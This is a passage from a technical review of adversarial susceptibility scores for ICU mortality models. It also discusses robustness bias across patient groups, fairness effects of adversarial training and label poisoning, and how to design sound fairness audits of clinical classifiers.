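$$\text{GMP}_{ij}=\max_k|\Delta_{ijk}|\qquad \text{GAP}_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_k|\Delta_{ijk}|\qquad \text{GPP}_{ij}=\frac{\#\{k:\Delta_{ijk}\neq0\}}{n}$$

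GMP is the largest change to the entry in any patient, GAP is the average change, and GPP is the share of patients whose entry the attack altered. The susceptibility score is GMP × GPP. The researchers add it up over the 48 hours to get one score for each measurement:

$$S_{ij}=\text{GMP}_{ij}\times\text{GPP}_{ij}\qquad S_j=\sum_{i=1}^{48}S_{ij}$$

GAP, the average change, equals GPP multiplied by the average change among the patients whose entry the attack altered. The score multiplies GPP by the maximum change instead, so it is never lower than GAP.

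Suppose we attack two models on the same four patients and measure only the change in each patient's last sodium reading. The attack on model B changes no other entries. The attack on model A flips the predictions for patients 1 and 3 by changing other entries, so their sodium change is 0.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | GMP | GPP | GAP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
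| Model A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A's sodium score is three times model B's, even though an error of 0.05 in the sodium reading flips model B's prediction for every patient. Under model A, the attack changed sodium for only two patients, and had to move it two and six times as far to flip their predictions.

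### Which measurements scored highest

Over half of the model's correct predictions of survival flipped to death when the attack altered about 3% of a patient's entries (roughly 27 of 912), with no change above 0.15. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The tests of RADAR showed the same difference, which its developers attributed to the rarity of deaths. That can't explain it here, because this LSTM was trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors.

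The table gives the eight measurements that ranked in the top six of the 19 in at least one direction. The figures after ± presumably show the variation across the five test sets.

| Measurement | Survival to death: score | Rank | Death to survival: score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.64 ± 0.13 | 1 | 1.48 ± 0.21 | 2 |
| PaCO2 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 2 | 0.43 ± 0.39 | 9 |
| Bicarbonate | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 3 | 0.56 ± 0.27 | 4 |
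| Glucose | 0.51 ± 0.12 | 4 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 16 |
| Creatinine | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.95 ± 0.46 | 1 |
| Albumin | 0.39 ± 0.07 | 6 | 0.54 ± 0.23 | 6 |
| pH | 0.14 ± 0.12 | 12 | 0.54 ± 0.15 | 5 |
| Lactate | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 16 | 0.72 ± 0.33 | 3 |

PaCO2 is the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood, and lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The order of the first five in the survival-to-death ranking means little, because the gaps between them are about the same size as the variation. In the death-to-survival ranking, creatinine and sodium are well ahead of the rest.

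A measurement can rank high for one direction of attack and low for the other. Lactate ranks third when the attack changes a prediction of death to survival but 16th in the reverse direction, while glucose ranks 16th in the first direction and fourth in the second. Across all 19 measurements, the rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.3. A hospital that is mainly concerned about overlooking dying patients should therefore use the death-to-survival list.

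The six top-ranked measurements in each direction are all laboratory results, and temperature ranks last or next to last. The way the researchers filled in missing values may explain this. Most hourly laboratory entries are probably the patient's own average, so any departure from that average indicates a real test, and the model may have learned to react strongly to it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

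### Do the most recent hours matter most?

Sun and colleagues found that attacks mostly altered recent hours, which they attribute to the LSTM's gradual forgetting. In one test set, the three highest-scoring single entries for the survival-to-death attack were PaCO2, albumin and glucose at the final hour. Sodium, breathing rate and blood oxygen were more susceptible at earlier hours. This helps explain how sodium ranked first without being among those three entries, since its score for the whole period sums the contributions of all 48 hours.

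The padding exaggerates the pattern. Because half of the series cover 32 hours or less, the first 16 columns contain only filler for at least half of the patients. If the attack doesn't change the filler, GPP in those hours can't exceed about 50%, however sensitive the model is to early readings. Dividing by the number of patients in intensive care at each hour would correct this. The maps for single patients also show changes mostly in recent hours, so the effect is probably real but smaller than it appears in the cohort figures.

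The score also ignores the direction of each change, because it uses only absolute sizes. In the two patients the researchers discuss in detail, overestimating sodium about four to ten hours before the prediction pushed the model towards survival, while overestimating it at the final hour pushed the model towards death. The model may be reacting to rising sodium, which would be reasonable. A faulty analyser that read every sample slightly high would not create such a rise, so a hospital can't use the sodium score to estimate how much harm that analyser would do.

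For one of these patients, lowering creatinine helped change the model's prediction from survival to death, even though high creatinine is the usual warning sign. The model may have learned that low creatinine can reflect muscle loss from a long illness, or it may have picked up a quirk of the data. A doctor would want to know which, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why a model that is harder to flip can score higher

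The researchers' interpretation of GMP, the size of the largest changes, conflicts with their susceptibility score. They write that if GMP is high in most hours and measurements, the model is very certain of its predictions, because the attack must make large changes to flip them. This is sensible, but GMP is also one of the two factors in the score. If the attack altered the same entries but had to change each one by twice as much, the predictions would be twice as hard to flip, yet every susceptibility score would double.

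The conflict is clearest in a model that simply adds up weighted measurements. An attack that finds the smallest total change would flip every patient's prediction by altering the entry with the largest weight. For that entry, GPP is 100% and GMP is the change needed to flip the patient furthest from the decision boundary, so the score is that patient's distance to the boundary.

The published results also show this. The 19 scores sum to 4.99 for the survival-to-death attack and 9.13 for the death-to-survival attack, although the second was harder to carry out. The number of patients can't explain the higher death-to-survival total. A maximum over more patients tends to be larger, and the model correctly predicted about 5,700 survivors and 670 deaths in each test set, so the larger number of survivors should have raised the survival-to-death scores.

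The score makes more sense for comparing measurements within one model. A sparse attack concentrates its changes where they have the most effect, so an entry that it alters often and by a lot strongly influences the model. Even for this purpose, the average change would be better than GMP × GPP, because it reflects each entry's share of the attack's total change. But the average change shouldn't be used to compare models either, since it also ranks model A above model B in the four-patient example.

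To compare models, researchers could pick a realistic error for each measurement, such as 0.1, and count the patients whose prediction it flips when nothing else changes. In the example, this error would flip the predictions for all four patients under model B. Under model A, it would flip the prediction for patient 2 and perhaps those for patients 1 and 3, which the attack flipped by other means without testing sodium alone.

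### Other weaknesses of the score

Because GMP is a maximum, one unusual patient can determine the score. Suppose the attack alters an entry by 0.05 in 1,000 of 5,000 patients. GPP is then 20% and the score is 0.01. If one of those patients had needed a change of 0.6 instead, the score would be 0.12, twelve times as high, while the average change would rise by only about 1%. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum would make the score much more stable.

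A measurement with a score of zero may still be vulnerable to attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians can regard entries with a low GPP as more robust. In the earlier example, the attack altered only sodium because changing it was slightly more efficient than changing glucose, but an error of 0.122 in the glucose reading would also have flipped the prediction. When several measurements carry similar information, a sparse attack may concentrate on one, leaving the others with low scores even if they are vulnerable too.

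Some altered records may also be physically impossible. Blood pH depends on the ratio of bicarbonate to PaCO2. If PaCO2 rises from 40 to 50 mmHg while bicarbonate stays at 24 mmol/L, pH must fall from about 7.40 to 7.30, but the attack can raise PaCO2 without changing bicarbonate or pH. PaCO2 and bicarbonate rank second and third in the survival-to-death list, so such contradictions may have influenced the results. A hospital could catch them with a simple formula.

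The researchers attacked only patients whom the model had classified correctly. Judging by the averages, this left out about 4,800 survivors and about 800 of the 4,153 patients who died. They also don't state how the score treats patients whose predictions the attack failed to flip. These choices make it hard to compare scores between models, because a more accurate model would add hard cases to the cohort, which alone would change the scores.

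The five rounds of training gave similar results, but they all used the same network design. Sun and colleagues chose a simple one because they thought an overly complex network might be less stable. They did not test that belief or compare models of different accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether predictions flip more easily in more accurate models. They also did not calculate separate scores for different patient groups.

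### Later work

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, extended the idea from single entries to patterns over time. Their attack, TSAttack, uses the way a record changes from hour to hour. They use the altered records to find "susceptible temporal patterns" in a patient's history, which they hope will help doctors decide what to monitor. Like Sun and colleagues, they tested their method on MIMIC-III.

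A pattern is more useful than a single hour in cases like the sodium one, where a high reading pushed the prediction one way at one hour and the other way a few hours later. But Zhang and colleagues look for patterns in individual records, so their method doesn't replace the cohort score or fix its dependence on the maximum. They report that TSAttack performs better as an attack, but this doesn't show that monitoring the patterns would help patients.

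Other researchers have used the attack more than the score. Wang and colleagues based the attacks in their RADAR tests on a similar objective. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues came closer to a cohort-level score by counting how often their attack on survival models added each diagnosis. This count is similar to GPP, but for diagnosis codes instead of hourly readings.

A hospital may not be able to calculate the score for a model it buys, because the attack needs the model's gradients. Ye and colleagues point out that most real models run as cloud services whose users can't see the parameters. The hospital would have to ask the vendor for the map or use a black-box attack such as Ye and colleagues' MedAttacker, which could in principle supply the counts for GPP.

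### Could the score decide which blood tests to repeat?

Sun and colleagues propose using the score to decide how often to order laboratory tests. Nurses routinely record vital signs for every intensive-care patient, but blood tests cost money, especially over a long stay. A doctor would run the model at admission, then use the scores to decide which tests to repeat and when. The researchers expect this to save money without making patient assessments less accurate, but they did not test it.

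The proposal is mistaken because how strongly a test influences the model is different from how much a new result would tell the doctor. Repeating a sodium test is useful only if the sodium level may have changed since the last one, and the score contains no information about that. The score also does not reflect other reasons for a test. Potassium ranks only 10th and 14th in the two lists, but doctors check it often because a dangerous level can stop the heart.

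The map's timing is also doubtful, because Sun and colleagues aligned every record to its last hour. The map therefore shows which readings matter in the hours before the prediction, not just after admission. If the records ran to the end of each stay, the model learned from the final two days before death or discharge, which may look very different from the first day.

There is also a practical obstacle, because hospitals often order blood tests in groups. The researchers' example of an expensive test is the comprehensive metabolic panel, which reports eight of their 13 laboratory measurements, including sodium, potassium, creatinine and glucose. Knowing that sodium has a higher score than potassium therefore wouldn't save a test, although the scores might help a doctor choose between a panel and a separate test for lactate.

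The map for an individual patient seems more useful than the cohort score. If a change of 3 mmol/L in the latest sodium result would flip a patient's prediction, the doctor could repeat that test before acting on the prediction. This warning would need only the size of the change that flips the prediction and the usual error of the test, so it would avoid the problems with maximums and cohort size.

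## Could susceptibility scores show that some patient groups are served worse?

Susceptibility measures could show that a model serves some patient groups worse than others. Two groups can have equal accuracy while small input changes flip one group's correct predictions far more often. But a higher flip rate doesn't prove unfairness, because one group may include more borderline patients. No clinical study seems to have compared patient groups in a way that separates these explanations.

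The cohort-level score for patient records is a poor way to compare patient groups. As the last section showed, it can rise when predictions are harder to flip, so the group with the higher score may be the safer one. The majority group could also score higher just because it is larger. Distance to the decision boundary is a better measure for this purpose.

### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term "robustness bias" for a model whose decision boundary lies much closer to one group than to everyone else. For a group P and a distance τ (tau), they take the people whom the model classifies correctly and calculate the share who lie further than τ from the boundary. Robustness bias is the gap between that share inside the group and outside it:

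$$RB(P,\tau)=\Big|\Pr\big(d(x)>\tau \mid x\in P,\ \hat y=y\big)-\Pr\big(d(x)>\tau \mid x\notin P,\ \hat y=y\big)\Big|$$

Here d(x) is the smallest change that flips the prediction for person x, y is the true label and ŷ is the model's prediction. If 80% of correctly classified women and 95% of correctly classified men lie further than τ from the boundary, the robustness bias is 0.15. A perfect attack limited to changes no larger than τ would flip 20% of the women's correct predictions and 5% of the men's. A model is free of robustness bias only if these shares are about equal for all groups at every τ.

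Nanda and colleagues illustrate the idea with two classifiers that sort the same points without errors. The points belong to two subgroups, drawn as circles and crosses. Under one classifier, an attacker with a fixed budget can flip the classification of 70% of the circles and 30% of the crosses. Under the other, the same attacker can flip 30% of each. Because neither classifier makes errors on the original points, an audit of accuracy, missed cases and false alarms would find nothing wrong with either.

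Robustness bias combines two common ideas of fairness, which *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes separately. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes. A flip breaks that rule because the model gives different answers for the original and altered records, which are almost identical. Group fairness requires a model to perform about equally well for different groups. Robustness bias measures whether flips affect one group more than others.

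### What Nanda and colleagues found in photographs

The distance to the boundary is easy to calculate exactly for a linear model but not for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in two ways. They used two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to search for a small change that flips the prediction. The size of that change is an upper bound on the true distance. They also used randomised smoothing, which gives a lower bound, but only for a version of the model that averages its answers over noisy copies of the input. That version may have a different boundary from the original.

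They used only non-medical images, from the CIFAR collections of everyday photographs and two sets of faces, UTKFace and Adience. The task for the face sets was to predict a person's age group. UTKFace has about 23,700 photographs labelled by gender and race, and Adience is labelled by gender. The researchers acknowledge that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and use it only to show that the bias can occur.

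They tested the estimates on linear models, for which they could calculate exact distances. For 151 groups, defined by class, gender or race, they checked whether each method correctly identified the group as more or less resistant than the others. Each of the two attacks was right for 125 groups (83%) and smoothing for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time, so smoothing was only about 17 percentage points better than guessing. On neural networks, the two attacks agreed with each other in 708 of 755 comparisons, but smoothing agreed with them only 54% of the time on CIFAR-100.

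All the final networks tested on UTKFace were less resistant on faces labelled Black and on people aged 40 to 60, and more resistant on faces labelled Asian and on children up to 15. Other age groups were resistant in some networks and fragile in others, so the gaps depend on both the data and the model. On Adience, resistance differed little between men and women. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs already had gaps between groups after one pass through the UTKFace images, and some of those gaps persisted through further training.

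The results on race are suggestive but hard to interpret, because the researchers defined their measure only for correctly classified people, then divided by everyone in the group when plotting the curves. Suppose a model is right about 60% of one group and 75% of another, and the correct cases in both groups have the same distribution of distances from the decision boundary. The less accurate group's curve would be a fifth lower at every distance, even though its correct predictions are just as hard to flip. The networks were only 66% to 71% accurate on UTKFace, so differences in accuracy between races could explain some of the gap.

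Age could also explain part of the difference. The researchers compared age groups and race groups separately, and predictions for children's faces were the hardest to flip. If the photographs labelled Asian include more children, that alone would make the group look more resistant.

Another weakness of their summary score is that it uses the area under each group's curve, which equals the group's average distance to the boundary when misclassified people count as zero. Nanda and colleagues argue that fairness under attack should depend on how many people are within the attacker's reach, not on average distance. Suppose everyone in one group lies at distance 2, while half of a second group lies at 0.5 and half at 3.5. The areas are the same, but an attacker who can make changes of size 1 can flip the predictions for half of the second group and nobody in the first.

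The researchers also showed that developers can reduce the gap by adding an estimate of robustness bias to the training loss. Such a penalty may not help the worse-off group, because the gap also shrinks when predictions for the better-off group become easier to flip. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) mentions earlier research in which methods for reducing bias made image models worse for every group.

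### Two patient groups under one model

Suppose a model predicts whether 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease. In both groups, a small change to the input flips 50% of the model's correct predictions when the predicted risk is near the threshold for diagnosis, and 5% otherwise.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90 | 80 |
| Near the threshold | 10, of which 5 flip | 40, of which 20 flip |
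| Other correct predictions | 80, of which 4 flip | 40, of which 2 flip |
| Overall flip rate | 9 of 90 (10%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |

Group B's correct predictions flip nearly three times as often as group A's because more of them are near the threshold (half, compared with one in nine). In both groups, 50% of correct predictions near the threshold flip, compared with 5% of those elsewhere.

The difference in accuracy is not the cause of group B's flip rate. If the model were right about 90 patients in group B, with 45 of them near the threshold, it would be equally accurate for both groups, and group B's flip rate would still be 27.5%.

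Matching patients can also show a gap that doesn't appear in the overall rates. Suppose the model is right about 90 patients in each of groups C and D, and 18 of those predictions flip in each group, a rate of 20%. In group C, 30 patients are near the threshold and 15 of them flip, along with three of the other 60. In group D, only ten are near the threshold, but eight of them flip, along with ten of the other 80. Group D's predictions are easier to flip both near the threshold (80% against 50%) and away from it (12.5% against 5%). The overall rates are equal only because group D has fewer patients near the threshold.

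When an auditor compares patients near the threshold, it makes more sense to match them on the model's predicted risk than on their distance to the decision boundary. That distance determines whether a prediction flips, so matching on it would remove any gap between groups automatically. The distance is roughly the model's margin divided by its total gradient, as explained in the earlier comparison of transformers with convolutional networks. Patients with the same predicted risk have the same margin, so any gap that remains between groups comes from the gradient, meaning that the same small change to the input moves the predicted risk further in one group than in the other.

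### Is a gap fair if matching removes it?

Group B's scores could be near the threshold for two reasons. Its patients may be at intermediate risk, so no model could sort them confidently using the available measurements. Or the model may have learned too little about group B to tell its sick patients from its healthy ones, so it gives them all middling scores.

Comparing predicted risks with outcomes doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose the model gives 40 patients in group B a risk of 45%, and 18 of them have the disease. The predictions are well calibrated, since 18 is 45% of 40. This could happen if each patient really had a 45% chance, but also if a scan showed a sign of disease in the 18 patients with the disease and not in the other 22, and the model had never learned to use that sign in this group.

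A developer could test this by retraining the model with many more patients from group B. If the scores spread out towards high and low risk and become more accurate, the model had missed information in the patients' measurements. If they stay in the middle, the risk is probably intermediate given those measurements. Even then, a different blood test or scan might separate high-risk from low-risk patients, and the hospital may have chosen measurements that work better for group A.

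There is good reason to suspect that medical models lack information about some patient groups. Xu and colleagues report that two widely used medical databases, UK Biobank and TCIA, contain mostly White patients and few Black or Asian ones. They also cite research on three large chest X-ray collections, which found that models more often missed disease in women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status. Neither finding measures flips, but both are consistent with models having learned less about some groups.

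If group B's risk really is intermediate, demanding equal flip rates would be a mistake. Xu and colleagues make a similar objection to demographic parity, which requires a model to diagnose the same share of every group even when the disease is more common in some groups. But the hospital still chooses the threshold, and if the threshold is where group B's risks cluster, small measurement errors will determine the treatment of many more patients in group B than in group A. The hospital could repeat the test or ask a doctor to review every borderline case, and most of this extra care would go to group B.

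### Does adversarial training widen the gaps?

Adversarial training should make predictions harder to flip, but it may protect some people better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that it can cause serious differences between classes, both in accuracy on unaltered data and in resistance to attack. These classes are the labels a model predicts, such as "sick" or "healthy", not patient groups such as women or men.

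The mechanism is easiest to see when one class varies more than the other, which Hu and colleagues say is the kind of case the 2020 paper analysed. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 in sick patients, with a standard deviation of 2. The two groups are equally common, and the model predicts disease above a single cut-off. A cut-off of about 2.22 gives the fewest errors. If an attacker can move each measurement by up to 1, the cut-off that gives the fewest errors rises to about 2.66.

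| Cut-off | False alarms among healthy patients | Missed disease among sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2.22 (best without attack) | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 2.66 (best under attack) | 0.4% | 4.7% |

These error rates are for patients whose data has not been altered. The healthy patients are tightly packed, so an attack that pushes them towards the cut-off would change the predictions for many of them, and the best defence is to move the cut-off away from them. This lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but the model misses more sick patients, and the gap between the two error rates grows from under two points to over four.

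Hu and colleagues prove that a similar gap appears when the classes vary equally but one is rarer. Their example in which the best robust model misclassifies half of the rare class, described earlier, shows why. For that example, the error rates on unaltered data are

$$\text{rare class: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2s}-D\right)\qquad \text{common class: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln R}{2s}-D\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and R is how many times more common one class is than the other. D measures how well the model separates the classes on unaltered data, and s is the separation assumed in setting its cut-off. The best ordinary model uses all the features and has D = s = 4. If R is about 7.4, ln R is 2 and the rare class's error rate is Φ(−3.75), which is almost zero.

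The best robust model ignores the weak features, which lowers D to 2. It is also designed for an attack that erases three quarters of the signal in each strong feature, which lowers s to 0.5. With the classes this close together, the best rule relies heavily on which class is more common. The imbalance term rises from 0.25 to 2 and cancels D, so the error rate for the rare class is Φ(0), or 50%.

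According to the theorem, when the classes are unequal in size, the best robust model always has a wider gap in clean accuracy between them than the best ordinary model, and the gap grows with the imbalance until the rare class's error rate reaches 50%. The theorem assumes bell-shaped data, equal variation in both classes, a linear model and unlimited data. Imbalance has a different effect when the data have heavier tails, though the researchers' experiments suggest that the theory may extend to more complex models and real data.

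A gap between classes can become a gap between patient groups if a disease is more common in one of them. Suppose a robust model misses half of all sick patients and makes no errors on healthy ones. Its accuracy is 97.5% in a group where 5% have the disease and 90% in a group where 20% do. For every 1,000 patients, it misses 25 cases in the first group and 100 in the second. Its miss rate is 50% in both groups, so comparing only miss rates would not reveal the difference.

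Researchers have since proposed several methods to make adversarial training work more equally across classes. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) described the results as still unsatisfactory.

### Corrupted training labels

An attacker can also harm one patient group by corrupting a model's training data. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) did this to a model that detects signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Using a public collection of 26,684 X-rays, they targeted one patient group at a time and changed between 0% and 100% of its pneumonia training labels to "no finding". They did not alter the test images.

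The researchers measured a group's vulnerability by how quickly its rate of missed pneumonia diverged from the model's overall rate as they corrupted more labels. This score was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. The small difference is weak evidence that women are generally more vulnerable, because the score for women alone fell to 3.18 and 3.12 when the researchers tested the models on two other collections of X-rays. Scores varied more by age, from 0.94 for patients aged 40–60 to 3.85 for those aged 20 or under.

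Kulkarni and colleagues changed what the model learned, while a flip comes from a small change to one patient's input after training, so these figures don't measure a group's susceptibility to flips. A model could resist every small change to an X-ray and still miss pneumonia in women because it was trained on mislabelled scans of women. Developers can find that problem by calculating accuracy for each group on correctly labelled test images. Robustness bias can exist even when accuracy is equal across groups.

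Jones and colleagues help explain when such corruption harms only one group. They mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained models on several types of medical image. The damage depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart. On chest X-rays, a separate model could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the mislabelled group generally lost the most accuracy. On retinal photographs, the AUROC for sex was 0.64. Where the AUROC for identifying a patient's group was below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

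Whether a model can identify a patient's group from the scan may also affect flips. If it can, it may learn a separate rule for each group, and patients in one group may be closer to their rule's decision boundary than patients in another. If it can't tell the groups apart, differences in susceptibility are more likely to come from the groups' mix of cases. Nobody has tested this.

### Other meanings of "adversarial"

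Two clinical studies from 2026 use the words "adversarial", "robustness" and "subgroup" together, but neither measures flips. In *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) predicted drops in blood pressure during dialysis. Their "adversarial training" is a form of adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict from the main model's internal features whether an episode is a recurrence, and the main model learns features that make this harder to predict. They don't alter any patient's data, and they use "robustness" to mean similar performance for patients with higher and lower blood pressure at the start of dialysis.

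The study still matters for fairness because the more accurate model was much worse for one group. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a fall in blood pressure from its starting value.

| Model | All sessions | Higher starting pressure | Lower starting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.836 |
| With details of earlier episodes | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.657 |
| With those details and debiasing | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.709 |

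Adding details of earlier episodes raised the overall AUROC by 0.030 but widened the gap between the groups from 0.035 to 0.231. Debiasing reduced the gap to 0.168, still almost five times as large as in the basic model. The test set had 2,588 dialysis sessions but only 14 patients, so a few patients could strongly affect the result for either group. Kim and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow because many sessions come from the same patients.

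In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on models that detect Parkinson's disease. One reverses 5% of the training labels. The other adds a marker to the records that matches a patient's group, such as race, 90% of the time. Neither attack flips a prediction by making a small change to a finished patient record.

The study's tables don't support its claim that the attacks greatly reduced accuracy and fairness. For example, the study says that label corruption lowered a decision tree's accuracy from 81.50% to 71.10% in the analysis by race, but according to the table's caption, those figures compare the model without and with a method for reducing bias. The study's results without an attack make it possible to separate the effect of the attack from that of the method.

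| Decision tree, analysis by race | No attack | Corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias reduction | 82.12% | 81.50% |
| With bias reduction | 74.56% | 71.10% |

Corrupting the labels lowered performance by 0.6 points without bias reduction and 3.5 points with it, so most of the ten-point drop came from the attempt to make the model fairer. The fairness results are also unreliable. Muhammad and colleagues describe a change in the gap between groups from −0.46 to −0.105 as a loss of fairness, although the gap moved closer to zero, which means equal treatment. They also report a recall of about 70% and a true positive rate of 0.05 for the same model, but recall and true positive rate are the same quantity.

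### What a sound audit needs

An audit of group susceptibility would test one model, or several versions of it, on patients from each group and count the correct predictions that flip under attack. The closest published example is the comparison of men's and women's messages to language models, which applied a few fixed wording changes instead of searching for the most harmful one. There is a lot of research on both attacks and fairness, so a full clinical audit may exist under another name.

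An auditor should report missed disease and false alarms separately, because they harm patients in different ways and one may be easier to cause than the other. Sun and colleagues found it easier to change a prediction from survival to death than the reverse. Suppose a change flips 50% of correct survival predictions and 20% of correct death predictions in each of two groups. If deaths make up 5% of the correct predictions in one group and 25% in the other, the overall flip rates are 48.5% and 42.5%. The group with more deaths looks safer, although the flip rates in each direction are the same for both groups.

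The auditor should report flip rates before and after matching patients on predicted risk. The unmatched rate shows what share of patients in each group is exposed, and the matched rate shows whether the model is more sensitive to small changes in one group. Two broad bands, such as "near" and "far", may be too coarse, because one group's patients could still be closer to the threshold within each band. Where possible, the auditor should also match on a risk estimate that doesn't come from the model, such as one from a panel of doctors, since the model's own score may be less informative for one group.

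**An audit needs enough patients.** In the example of groups A and B, the overall flip rates differ by 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 29 points. This is fairly convincing evidence of an overall gap, but the evidence that matching removes it is very weak. Near the threshold, five of ten cases flip in one group and 20 of 40 in the other, a difference of zero with an interval of about −35 to +35 points. An audit would need nearly 400 correct borderline cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. If only one in nine of a group's correct cases is borderline, as in group A, the audit would need about 3,500 correct cases from that group.

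Many clinical datasets are far too small to show whether a model serves some patient groups worse. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* had only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over the age of 50 in each test set, so one or two cases could change recall by many points. Its method narrowed the gap between age groups in three of five runs and widened it in one. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* could not report results by race for one eye disease because fewer than 3.7% of the patients in the dataset were Black. When a group is this small, the auditor should say that the data can't show whether there is a gap, instead of reporting that there is none.

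If the same patient appears many times, as in the dialysis study, the auditor should calculate confidence intervals by resampling patients rather than visits. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Kulkarni and colleagues defined 17 groups by age, sex or both. If an auditor ran 17 independent tests at the 5% level, there would be a 58% chance of finding at least one gap even if none existed. Overlap between the groups would change that figure but not remove the problem.

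A weak attack may fail more often on one group, making that group look safer than it is. The auditor should therefore use more than one attack, including one that doesn't need gradients. Results should be reported at several values of the limit ε, because the ranking of two groups can change with ε, as the ranking of two models can. Training the model several times would show whether a gap between groups comes from the data or from one particular version of the model.

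Using the same ε for every patient assumes that measurement errors are the same size in every group. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that skin conductance readings differ between races, which can make diagnosis harder for some patients. If a device is twice as noisy for one group, that group's predictions could flip more often in practice, even if an audit with a fixed ε finds equal flip rates. The auditor should estimate the usual error for each group and test changes of that size as well.

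**Reliable labels.** Flip rates usually cover only the patients the model classified correctly, so they depend on the test labels. Suppose doctors have often missed a disease in women and recorded them as healthy. A model that repeats the mistake is counted as correct, and if a small change to the input makes it detect the disease, the audit records a harmful false alarm. Jones and colleagues warn that at least some of the public datasets they used may already contain such missed diagnoses. Specialists could estimate how common the problem is by relabeling a sample from each group without seeing the model's answers.

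If a gap remains after these checks, the auditor can look for its cause by comparing which measurements the attacks alter in each group. The average change to each measurement is more useful here than the cohort-level score. For example, if flips among women mostly involve small changes in creatinine, the developers could check whether the model applies a normal range that it learned mainly from men.
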